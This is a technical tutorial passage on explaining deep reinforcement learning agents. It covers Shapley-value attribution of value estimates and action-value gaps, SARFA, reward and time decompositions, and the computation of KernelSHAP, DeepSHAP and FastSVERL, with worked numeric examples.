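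None of the three explanations covers how uncertain the return is. After the first clue in Mastermind, for example, the return is equally likely to be 0 or −1, which the estimate of −0.5 does not show. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to the variance of the return and separates the part due to missing features from the part due to randomness in the environment.

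| Question | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|
| Which features made the agent likely to turn right here? | Behaviour, for the probability of turning right |
| How much does the agent's return depend on seeing this feature in this state? | Outcome, with features hidden in this state only |
| How much would the agent lose if this feature were missing for the whole trip? | Outcome, with features hidden in every state |
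| Which features make the critic's output lower than usual? | Prediction, using the critic's estimate |
| Which features would help an observer to forecast the return? | Prediction, using the observer's estimate |
| Which features make the return uncertain? | Variance of the return |
| Why was the return in this particular episode so low? | None of these alone, because chance also affects a single return |

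## When does attributing an action value explain why the action was preferred?

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest action value, so its choice depends only on the differences between action values. But every action value also includes the value of the state itself, which is the same for all actions and often much larger than the differences, as it was in Seaquest. An attribution of a single action value covers both parts, so the features with the largest attributions may have had no effect on the choice.

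Suppose a game character can go straight or turn left. It has plenty of health, and there is an obstacle ahead. The baseline is 2 for both actions, and the attributions are:

| | Go straight | Turn left | Left minus straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Health | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Obstacle | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Action value | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Health contributes the most to both action values, but it raises them equally. The obstacle accounts for the whole gap of 2. Someone who saw only the "turn left" column might miss this and conclude that the character turns left because it is healthy.

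### Subtracting one attribution from another

The last column of the table comes from subtracting one attribution from the other. For Shapley values, this gives exactly the same result as attributing the gap directly. Let $a$ and $b$ be two actions. If only the features in $C$ are known, the predicted gap is

$$\hat q_{s,a}(C) - \hat q_{s,b}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\big[\hat q(s',a) - \hat q(s',b)\big]$$

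Both predictions average over the same states with the same weights, so their difference is the average gap, which is the characteristic function for attributing the gap. The linearity axiom then gives

$$\phi_i(\hat q_a - \hat q_b) = \phi_i(\hat q_a) - \phi_i(\hat q_b)$$

The same argument works for marginal imputation, provided that both actions use the same reference states.

Integrated gradients also satisfy linearity, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists among the standard axioms for methods with a baseline input. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so with a shared baseline input $x'$,

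$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (\hat q_a - \hat q_b)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \text{IG}_i(\hat q_a) - \text{IG}_i(\hat q_b)$$

The derivatives are taken along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. An engineer who already has an attribution for each action value can therefore explain a preference between any two actions by subtracting one attribution from the other, without running the network again.

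### When the two actions have different baselines

In the table, the two baselines cancel. In general they don't, and the contributions then add up to the gap minus the usual gap:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(\hat q_a - \hat q_b) = \big[\hat q(s,a) - \hat q(s,b)\big] - \big[\text{baseline}_a - \text{baseline}_b\big]$$

In the road signs example, the baseline is 8.5 for a left turn and 3.5 for a right turn, so left is usually better by 5.

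| Junction | Left minus right | Usual gap | Contribution of each feature to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 9 − (−1) = 10 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Far | 8 − 8 = 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

At the near junction, the arrow and the distance together account for only half of left's lead. They explain why that lead is larger than usual. At the far junction, the two turns are equally good, yet each feature contributes −2.5 because left has lost its usual lead.

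The usual gap can be the whole explanation. In the four-square grid, moving north has a value of 8 or 9, depending on the row. If moving east leaves the agent in the same row, it wastes one step and has a value of 7 or 8. North is then better by 1 in every square, so no coordinate contributes to the gap. The behaviour attributions for this grid were also zero.

An attribution can explain the whole gap if the two actions are equally good in the reference state. With the far junction as the reference, the contributions at the near junction add up to the full 10. But computing Shapley values then requires action values for signs that combine the near arrow with the far distance, which the car never sees.

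A more serious problem arises if the two attributions use different reference inputs, or baselines. Suppose each unit of health adds 10 to both action values, and the character's health is 1. Health contributes 10 with a baseline health of 0, but 5 with a baseline of 0.5. If an engineer uses the first baseline for turning left and the second for going straight, then subtracts the attributions, health appears to account for 5 points of the gap between the action values. Those 5 points come entirely from the difference in baselines, because health affects both actions equally.

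### Advantages and averages over the alternatives

Linearity applies to advantages too:

$$\phi_i(\text{adv}_a) = \phi_i(\hat q_a) - \phi_i(\hat v)$$

But the advantage of the action an agent takes can be uninformative. For the car, the advantage of turning left is 0 at both junctions, so neither feature of the sign can contribute to it, even though the sign prevents a wrong turn. The advantage of turning right varies from 0 at the far junction to −10 at the near one, where each feature contributes −2.5.

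In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead compare the best action $a^*$ with a specific alternative $a$. Their Counterfactual Shapley Values attribute the difference $Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$ to the state features. They tested the method on three small tasks, GridWorld, FrozenLake and Taxi. They also propose averaging this difference over all the actions, which gives $Q(s,a^*)$ minus the unweighted average of the action values. The duelling network makes the same comparison in its formula for combining the two streams.

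The average is convenient when there are many actions, but one very bad action can dominate it. Suppose the game character could also step backwards into a pit, with a value of −20. The average action value is then (8 + 6 − 20) / 3 = −2, and turning left is better than average by 10. Most of that margin comes from the pit, even though going straight was the only close alternative to turning left.

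Shi and colleagues consider only fully learned policies, because a partly trained agent's action values may be inaccurate. That restriction makes sense if the aim is to learn which action is actually better and why, but it is unnecessary for explaining the agent's own choice. A DQN agent with wrong action values still chooses by comparing them, so attributing the difference between two actions' values to input features may show which feature led to the mistake.

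### Squared changes lose the comparison

Blur maps cannot be subtracted in this way if they plot squared changes. In the example, hiding the obstacle changes the value of going straight from 6 to 7 and the value of turning left from 8 to 7. Hiding health lowers both values by 5. Half the squared change is then:

| Hidden feature | Map for straight | Map for left | Left map minus straight map | Map of the gap itself |
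|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | ½ × 2² = 2 |

Subtracting the maps gives zero for both features, so the obstacle seems as irrelevant as health. If $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are the changes in the two action values, the map of the gap is

$$\tfrac12(\delta_a - \delta_b)^2 = \tfrac12\delta_a^2 + \tfrac12\delta_b^2 - \delta_a\delta_b$$

The last term depends on whether the two values move in the same direction. Squaring each change separately discards that information, as does taking absolute gradients. Signed changes and signed gradients keep it, so the simplest remedy is to compute the gap between the two values first and square it afterwards, if at all.

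### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a perturbation method for explaining one chosen action. Its main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so methods based on changes in the state value or in a single action value highlight that queen, even though it has no part in the tactic.

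To remove such shared effects, SARFA first converts the action values into relative scores with the softmax function. For the chosen action $\hat a$,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the state after hiding a feature. Adding the same amount to every action value leaves $P$ unchanged, so $\Delta p$ is zero for a feature that affects all actions equally. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

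The second property, relevance, reduces the score of a feature that changes how the other actions compare with one another. SARFA applies the softmax again with the chosen action left out, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the remaining actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, compares $P_{\text{rem}}$ after the perturbation with $P_{\text{rem}}$ before it. The saliency $S$ is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity score $K$:

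$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either of its inputs is low.

In an example with three actions, the game character can also turn right, where a closed gate blocks the road. The action value is 8 for turning left and 6 for each of the other two actions.

| Hidden feature | Left | Straight | Right | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
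| Health | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Gate | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

SARFA correctly gives health a score of zero. Its treatment of the gate is more debatable. Hiding the gate doesn't change the value of turning left, so $K$ lowers the gate's score, though only from 0.48 to 0.45. Yet the gate accounts for the whole difference in value between turning left and turning right. Similarly, removing a black pawn in the chess position makes a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues regard the pawn as irrelevant to the move that Stockfish played. The pawn is irrelevant to why that move works, but it helps explain why Stockfish preferred that move to the other bishop move.

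The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose two actions' values differ by 2, and hiding a feature halves that gap. Then $\Delta p$ is about 0.15. If every reward is ten times larger, the gap falls from 20 to 10, and $\Delta p$ is less than 0.0001 because the softmax is almost exactly 1 both before and after. The agent's choices are the same, but the feature no longer shows up on the map. A feature that counts against the chosen action also has a negative $\Delta p$, which takes the score outside the range from 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues specify.

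Chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, compared with 57% without any map and 41% or less with two earlier kinds of map. SARFA also agreed better than the earlier methods with experts' judgements of which pieces mattered in 100 puzzles. Both results concern usefulness to people, and a helpful map need not reflect what the program computes. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, separately tested whether maps reflect the agent's computation. They found that SARFA was best at identifying what affects the advantage, whereas a simpler method was best for the state value.

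### Splitting the value by type of reward

The methods so far take the action values as given and identify which state features affect them. Another approach is to train the agent to predict several quantities that together determine each action value. These predictions of what will happen can then explain the agent's preferences.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types, such as a crash penalty and a fuel cost. The agent learns a separate action value $Q_c$ for each type $c$, and acts on their sum:

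$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each component has to predict what will happen under the agent's actual policy. The update therefore first finds the best next action for the total, $a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$, and uses that action for every component:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\,]$$

An earlier algorithm, HRA, lets each component use its own best action instead. Suppose that in the next state one action leads to gold worth 10 and another to treasure worth 15. HRA's gold component predicts 10 and its treasure component predicts 15, for a total of 25, although the agent can collect only one. If both components use the same best action, they predict 0 and 15. In a grid task with both kinds of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues found an HRA agent that kept walking into a wall next to the treasure. The separate values showed that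 it did this because it expected to collect gold later if it didn't end the episode by taking the treasure.

To explain a preference for $a$ over $b$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract each component of $b$'s value from the matching component of $a$'s, $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$. Positive differences are advantages of $a$, and negative ones are disadvantages. If there are many reward types, they report the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. For example, if the differences are +6, +3, +1, −4 and −3, the disadvantages total 7, so the set contains the +6 and the +3.

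They applied this to LunarLander, whose reward includes shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning towards the real goal. Near the landing pad, the trained agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The smallest sufficient set consisted of the shaping rewards for velocity and for distance to the pad, although one would expect the risk of a crash to be the main reason. The rewards for landing safely and avoiding a crash had hardly any influence on this decision or most others. The agent landed well, so one would not have noticed this from its score alone.

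These differences show which types of reward account for a preference, but not which state features do. By linearity, each feature's contribution to $Q$ is the sum of its contributions to the components $Q_c$, so the two kinds of explanation can be combined. In the first example, the obstacle's contribution of +2 to the gap might consist of +3 from avoiding a collision and −1 from the longer route. An attribution of the total gap would show only the +2 and not the −1 it includes.

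### Splitting the value by predicted quantities

Reward types are not always informative. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 at every step until the episode ends, so there is only one reward type. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) let a designer choose other quantities for the agent to predict, such as how long the pole will stay within a safe range of angles.

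For each action, the network predicts a vector $\hat u(s,a)$ of these quantities, each summed over future steps with discounting. A second network $\hat C$ combines them into the action value:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\big(\hat u(s,a)\big)$$

A temporal-difference update trains the predictions, with the chosen quantities in place of the reward, and the usual DQN update trains the combining network. The predictions describe what will happen if the agent follows its own policy, hence the name "embedded self-predictions". The action values depend on the state only through these predictions, so the explanation uses the same quantities that determine the choice.

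If $\hat C$ is nonlinear, one can't simply multiply each difference in the predictions by a fixed weight. Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, with the predictions for the less preferred action $b$ as the baseline:

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\big[\hat u_i(s,a) - \hat u_i(s,b)\big]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the average derivative of $\hat C$ with respect to prediction $i$ along the straight line from $\hat u(s,b)$ to $\hat u(s,a)$. Using action $b$'s predictions as the baseline leaves no "usual gap" unexplained, because the line runs from one action's predictions to the other's. This baseline would not work if the inputs were state features, since both actions start from the same state.

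For example, let the action value be the chance of a safe landing times the sum of 6 and the remaining fuel. The preferred action has a predicted landing chance of 0.9 and predicted fuel of 2, so its value is 0.9 × (6 + 2) = 7.2. The other action has predictions of 0.5 and 4, so its value is 0.5 × (6 + 4) = 5. Between the two predictions, the average derivative of the action value is 9 for the chance of landing and 0.7 for fuel. The chance of landing therefore contributes 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to the preference and fuel contributes 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4, which add up to the gap of 2.2.

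Lin and colleagues found a flaw in a CartPole agent by explaining its choices in two mirror-image states. When the cart was near the right edge, the agent preferred to push left, mainly because of the cart's position. When the cart was near the left edge, the agent still preferred to push left, which would end the episode. The pole's angle dominated the explanation for this second choice. They conclude that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, probably because it had rarely been there during training.

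An explanation is sound in this sense if its contributions add up to the gap between the two actions' estimated values. This is a weak requirement, since many sets of weights give the same total, and integrated gradients are one way to choose among them. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the predictions are accurate. An agent may choose an action because it wrongly expects a safe landing, and the explanation would correctly report that expectation. In CartPole and LunarLander, the agents learned about as well as ordinary DQN agents, so the extra structure did little to hinder learning there, though it did require choosing which quantities to predict.

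### Splitting the value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split an action value by when the agent expects each reward. Their network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, and one further number for everything after that:

$$\hat q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^i R_{t+i+1} \mid s,a\big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+i+1} \mid s,a\Big]$$

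The network learns by shifting predictions back one step. The target for the first output is the reward just received. The target for each later output, except the final one, is the previous output's discounted prediction for the best action in the next state. The final output's target combines the last two predictions.

In a small example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which don't show how different the two routes are. Splitting the values by time step gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers to go down only because the rewards come sooner.

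Each output can have its own saliency map. Towers and colleagues made such maps for Breakout with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's convolutional layers. The map for the reward at the next step was brightest around the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead emphasised the bricks more than the ball. A map of the whole action value would have blended the two.

They also normalised both maps and subtracted one from the other. The result shows how the relative emphasis changes with time, but it doesn't attribute a difference in expected reward. Normalisation gives both maps the same range even if one output is far more sensitive to the image, so the subtraction rule for signed gradients no longer applies.

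The two maps also don't explain a choice, because they don't compare actions. To compare two actions, Towers and colleagues subtract their predicted rewards at each future step. In Seaquest, the agent predicted a similar reward for firing and for doing nothing, but slightly sooner for firing. After that, the predictions were the same. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire soon. One could attribute the difference at a single step to regions of the image, which would show both what favoured an action and when the agent expected the benefit.

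Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents to produce the split predictions. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals (399 and 387 in Breakout, for example) and had similar action values. But an engineer who uses this method is explaining the retrained agent, which may differ from the original in individual states.

### When a separate actor makes the choice

Some actor-critic agents do not estimate action values, so they have no gap between action values to explain. PPO's critic, for example, outputs only a state value. The same is true of A3C, which was used to train the Atari agents in the SARFA experiments. The action scores for those agents' saliency maps presumably came from the actor, in which case the maps explain the policy and not a value estimate.

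Some other critics do estimate action values, including the critic in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains the actor to favour actions with high estimates. The actor still selects the action, though. If the critic's estimate is 2 points higher for turning left than for going straight, but the actor usually goes straight, attributing the 2-point difference explains a preference that the agent doesn't act on. An engineer should first check that the actor and critic agree in the state of interest.

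An actor and critic can agree on the best action while relying on different features. In the example at the start, health adds 5 to both action values. A critic needs health to predict the return, but an actor could ignore it and still make the right choice. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes more generally that a single shared representation usually can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. It defines an optimal representation as the most compressed one that still allows the lowest possible training loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the critic's loss dominates the training of shared layers, the representation may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

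To explain the actor's preference, one can apply the subtraction rule to its logits. With $z_a$ and $z_b$ for the logits of two actions,

$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,b)}$$

Anything that raises all logits equally cancels out of the difference between two actions' logits, so each feature's contribution to that difference describes how much it favours one action over the other. An engineer can compare these contributions with the contributions to the gap between the critic's values for the same actions, but only by sign and relative size, because the units differ.

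Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, explain a SAC agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. They use approximate Shapley values to attribute the actor's outputs, which are pump voltages, to the state features. They call each output an "action value", meaning the size of the action rather than its expected return. To explain the expected return, they simulate the future and split the resulting rewards by type and time, without using the critic's estimate. The attributions show which sensor readings affect the voltage, and the simulation shows what is likely to follow from it. Neither shows which readings would make the critic prefer one voltage to another.

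## How are attributions computed for agents with many features and states?

Computing an exact Shapley value requires a prediction for every subset of the features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. With conditional imputation, each prediction is an average over states, so if there are $|S|$ states, one explanation can involve up to $2^n \times |S|$ terms.

The Minesweeper agent from earlier observes 16 squares and has about 175,000 possible states. The squares form 65,536 subsets, and averaging over up to 175,000 states for each subset gives about 11.5 billion terms. Conditional imputation reduces the computation somewhat, because the critic has to run only once per state and the averages for one subset of squares can be reused for every state. Marginal imputation needs far more runs of the critic, since most of its combined states are new inputs.

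Beechey and colleagues consider this 16-feature game to be roughly the limit of exact computation. Each additional feature doubles the number of feature subsets. For a Mastermind game with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, multiplying the number of subsets by the number of states gives about 2 × 10²² terms, which would take roughly 600,000 years to compute at a billion terms per second.

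Attributing the estimate to fewer, larger features, such as patches of neighbouring pixels, reduces the computation. Qian and colleagues compress four stacked Atari frames, 28,224 pixels in all, into 16 learned features before computing Shapley values for the agent's actions. The same step would work for a critic, but it would give attributions for the learned features, and someone would still have to find out what each one represents. The other methods keep the original features and approximate the Shapley values.

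### Sampling over feature orders

A Shapley value is an average over feature orders, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Beechey and colleagues write out the procedure for value estimates, although they don't test it. To find the contribution of feature $i$ in state $s$:

1. Put the features in a random order, and let $C$ be the features that come before $i$.
2. Draw a state $s'$ that matches $s$ on $C$ and $i$, and a state $s''$ that matches $s$ on $C$. States that the agent visits more often are more likely to be drawn.
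3. Record the difference $\hat v(s') - \hat v(s'')$.
4. Repeat many times and average the differences.

The arrow at the far junction in the road-sign example can come first or second in the order. If it comes first, $s'$ must be the far junction, with an estimate of 8, while $s''$ is equally likely to be either junction, so the difference is 0 or −1. If it comes second, both states must be the far junction and the difference is 0. A sample is therefore −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct −0.25.

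The standard error of this average is about 0.04 with 100 samples and about 0.004 with 10,000, so reducing the error by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many samples. The number of samples needed for a given error depends on how much the differences vary, not directly on the number of subsets, so sampling remains possible when $2^n$ is enormous. But an engineer has to repeat the procedure for every state, and again whenever the critic or the policy changes.

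The version above uses conditional imputation, so it needs matching states. The usual version in supervised learning assumes that the features are independent and uses marginal imputation, which does not need matching states.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which finds all the Shapley values of a state together by fitting a linear model. The linear model predicts the value of a subset by adding up one number $\phi_i$ for each known feature. KernelSHAP chooses these numbers to minimise a weighted squared error,

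$$\sum_{C} w(C)\Big[v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

where the outer sum leaves out the empty set and the full set. For those two sets the weight would be infinite, which amounts to a condition that the $\phi_i$ add up exactly to the gap from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the solution is the Shapley values.

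In state (3,6) of the dice game, the first die alone changes the prediction by −0.21, the second alone by +0.24, and both together by +0.01. Without the condition that the attributions add up to the total change, the best fit would be −0.21 and +0.24, which add up to 0.03 instead of 0.01. Because the two single-die subsets have equal weight, subtracting 0.01 from each value removes the excess of 0.02 with the least error and gives the −0.22 and +0.23 found earlier.

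With many features, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the subsets. It gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. For 16 features, a subset with one known feature has about 3,400 times the weight of a subset with eight, and the 32 subsets with either one feature known or one unknown account for about a third of the total weight. Each prediction also helps to determine every $\phi_i$. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than sampling over feature orders to reach similar accuracy.

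The regression works with any characteristic function. Lundberg and Lee define their values with conditional averages, but they simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal imputation. Assuming that the model is also linear allows each unknown feature to be replaced by its average, but this can cause large errors for a value network. Suppose the delivery robot with the nonlinear estimate $10 \cdot \min(1, 2x_1)\cdot(1 - x_2)$ is always at a distance of 0.5, and its battery is empty half the time and full half the time. Its average estimate is (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, but the estimate at the average battery level of 0.5 is 5.

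### DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP treats the critic as a black box. DeepSHAP, from the same paper, uses the critic's internal structure and needs only a backward pass through its layers. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity for the actual input with its activity for a reference input.

For each small component of the network, DeepSHAP splits the change in the component's output, relative to the reference, among its inputs. It divides each input's share by the change in that input to get a multiplier. It then multiplies these along each path from a feature to the network's output and adds up the results to get the feature's overall multiplier. The feature's attribution is that multiplier times the difference between the feature's value and its reference value.

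Suppose a tiny critic computes $h = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and outputs $\max(0, h)$. The input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), so $h$ rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2. The multiplier from $h$ to the output is therefore 2/3. The multipliers from the features to $h$ are 2 and 1, so the attributions are 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 for $x_1$ and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 for $x_2$.

With the same reference, the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Restoring $x_1$ alone raises the output to 1, while restoring $x_2$ alone leaves it at 0. DeepSHAP gets the total of 2 right but divides it differently, because it replaces the bent function with a straight line between the two endpoints. Lundberg and Lee take the average input as the reference, so DeepSHAP assumes both that the features are independent and that the model is linear. It is fast enough for large networks, but its errors depend on how nonlinear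 the network is between the average input and the actual one.

### Two networks that learn the explanation

All three methods compute the attributions from scratch for each state. FastSVERL, a method by Beechey and Şimşek, instead trains networks that produce explanations for every state. It follows FastSHAP, a method for supervised models, and uses conditional imputation.

The first network learns the characteristic function. During training, it receives a state with a random selection of features hidden and tries to predict the critic's estimate for the complete state. With $\hat u$ for its output, the loss is

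$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[\hat v(s) - \hat u(s_C)\big]^2$$

A fixed number outside the normal range replaces each hidden feature. This placeholder doesn't have the problem described earlier, because the new network trains with it and can learn that it means "unknown". The agent and its critic don't change. Beechey and Şimşek found that a number far outside the range made training unstable, so they used one just outside it.

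The loss can't reach zero, since states that look the same with some features hidden may have different estimates. For example, when both parts of the road sign are hidden, the network's best output is the baseline of 8.5, which leaves the squared error of 0.25 calculated earlier. If all four subsets are equally common in training, the lowest possible loss is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. A network that reaches this minimum outputs the conditional averages that the prediction game requires.

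The second network takes a complete state and outputs one number $\hat\phi_i(s)$ per feature. Its loss is the one from KernelSHAP, averaged over states:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\hat u(s_C) - \hat v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\Big]^2$$

Training draws the subsets in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights. Nothing forces the outputs to add up to the gap from the baseline, so a final correction divides whatever is left over equally among the features:

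$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i(s) + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\hat v(s) - \hat v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j(s)\Big)$$

At the far junction, either feature alone changes the prediction by −0.5, so the second network's best outputs are −0.5 and −0.5. They add up to −1, but the gap is −0.5, so the correction adds 0.25 to each output and gives the exact Shapley values of −0.25 each. If the network had wrongly output −0.6 and −0.4, the corrected values would be −0.35 and −0.15. These also add up to −0.5, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

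Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected outputs are exact for every state the agent visits if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights. After training, computing an explanation requires running the second network only once.

| Method | What replaces the unknown features | Work for each new state |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling over orders | Matching states, or any visited states | A new set of samples |
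| KernelSHAP | Usually any visited states | Many runs of the critic and a regression |
| DeepSHAP | The average input | One backward pass |
| FastSVERL | Matching states, through a trained network | One run of the second network |

### Replacing the first network with one sampled state

The first network takes a lot of computation to train, and its errors carry over to the second network. Beechey and Şimşek train the second network without it. Whenever the second network's loss requires $\hat u(s_C)$, they draw one visited state $s'$ that matches the known features and use the critic's estimate $\hat v(s')$ instead.

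In the dice game, suppose only the second die is known and it shows a 6. The average estimate is 0.90, but a single sampled state has an estimate of either 1 or about 0.67. Each sample is wrong, but a network that minimises squared error settles on what fits the average. The samples raise the loss by their variance, and the second network's weights have no effect on that variance. (The published proof treats the two losses as equal, which overlooks this constant, but the best weights are the same.)

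In a small Mastermind game, the sampled version finished learning to explain behaviour before the original version finished training its first network. It halved the total training time and was as accurate as a network trained on exact averages. Beechey and Şimşek report the same pattern for value estimates.

### How accurate are the learned attributions?

The main accuracy tests use a Mastermind game with two letters, two positions and two guesses. With 8 features and 53 states, the game is small enough to compute every exact Shapley value for a trained DQN agent. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the networks that explain behaviour and outcomes. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large compared with the behaviour attributions of 0.25 in the road-sign example.

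For value estimates, Beechey and Şimşek describe the error as low in three environments: this game, a seven-state grid, and a Mastermind game with 15 features and over 100,000 states. The Mastermind result is the most informative because the game is close to the largest case in which anyone could check the answer. In all three environments, the second network was less accurate when trained on the first network's outputs than when trained on exact averages.

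They also measured how training time grows, using grids with different numbers of dimensions and side lengths. For a fixed number of dimensions, the updates needed to explain value estimates grew roughly as a power of the number of states. For a fixed number of states, adding features made little difference. That comparison is somewhat artificial because a new feature usually adds states. In a grid with sides of length 10, each added dimension multiplies the number of states by ten.

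### Old data and changing policies

Both networks should train on states from the agent's current policy. If new experience is costly, the alternative is a replay buffer that also contains states from earlier policies. Beechey and Şimşek try to correct for this with importance weighting, which multiplies the loss for each stored state by

$$\frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t, a_t)}$$

Each weight is the probability of the stored action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In the 8-feature Mastermind game, the weights made the first network more accurate for value estimates, but fresh data from the current policy was still better.

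The correct weight would compare how often the two policies visit the state, which is hard to know. The ratio of action probabilities is a poor substitute. Suppose an earlier policy turned left 80% of the time in some state, and the current one does so 50% of the time. A stored left turn has a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a stored right turn 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the average weight is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. The average is 1 in every state where the earlier policy could take all the current policy's actions, so on average the weights don't reduce the influence of states the agent has stopped visiting.

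The results in the seven-state grid fit this analysis. Using the raw weights gave larger errors than using no weights. Dividing the weights by their total within each training batch gave the best results from old data, perhaps because it limits the rare, very large weights and gives more influence to actions the current policy would also take.

An engineer may also want explanations while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained both explanation networks alongside a DQN agent in the 8-feature game, making 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to them for every update to the agent. At first, the error in the attributions of the agent's value estimates was low at every ratio, but only because an untrained agent's estimates hardly depend on the features. The correct attributions are therefore near zero, and so are the untrained explanation network's outputs.

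When the agent's return began to rise sharply, the error jumped at ratios of 1:1 and 2:1. At 10:1 and 50:1, it stayed fairly low throughout. The explanations can therefore stay fairly accurate as the critic changes, at least in this small game, but the extra training may take much more computation than training the agent.

### Beyond the reach of exact answers

The largest tests use Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features. The main results concern explanations of behaviour, and an appendix repeats the test for value estimates. In both, the networks' losses levelled off after roughly 0.6 to 1.3 million updates. The number of updates needed didn't clearly increase from the smallest game to the largest, although the number of states grew more than six thousandfold. This is good evidence that training remains feasible. As Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge, it doesn't show that the attributions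 are accurate, because nobody can compute the exact values for comparison.

The final losses can't fill this gap, because the lowest possible loss is unknown and differs between games. For value estimates, the first network's loss was about 0.25 and 0.27 in the two smaller games and 0.03 in the largest, but this drop may mean only that the critic's estimates were easier to predict in the largest game.

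The second network's loss also has an unknown minimum. Suppose a state has three features, each of which alone reveals the whole gap of 1. The best uncorrected output is 0.6 for each feature. This is 0.4 too low for subsets with one feature and 0.2 too high for those with two, so the loss is (0.16 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.1. The correction then gives the right attribution of 1/3 to each feature, even though the loss is 0.1.

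*GRAIL* (2026) uses the FastSHAP approach to explain models of time series. Its network is about 1,000 times faster than the exact calculation, and its attributions always have the right sum. But the attributions became less faithful to the model on artificial data with little signal. They might also be less faithful for a critic whose estimates depend only weakly on the state.

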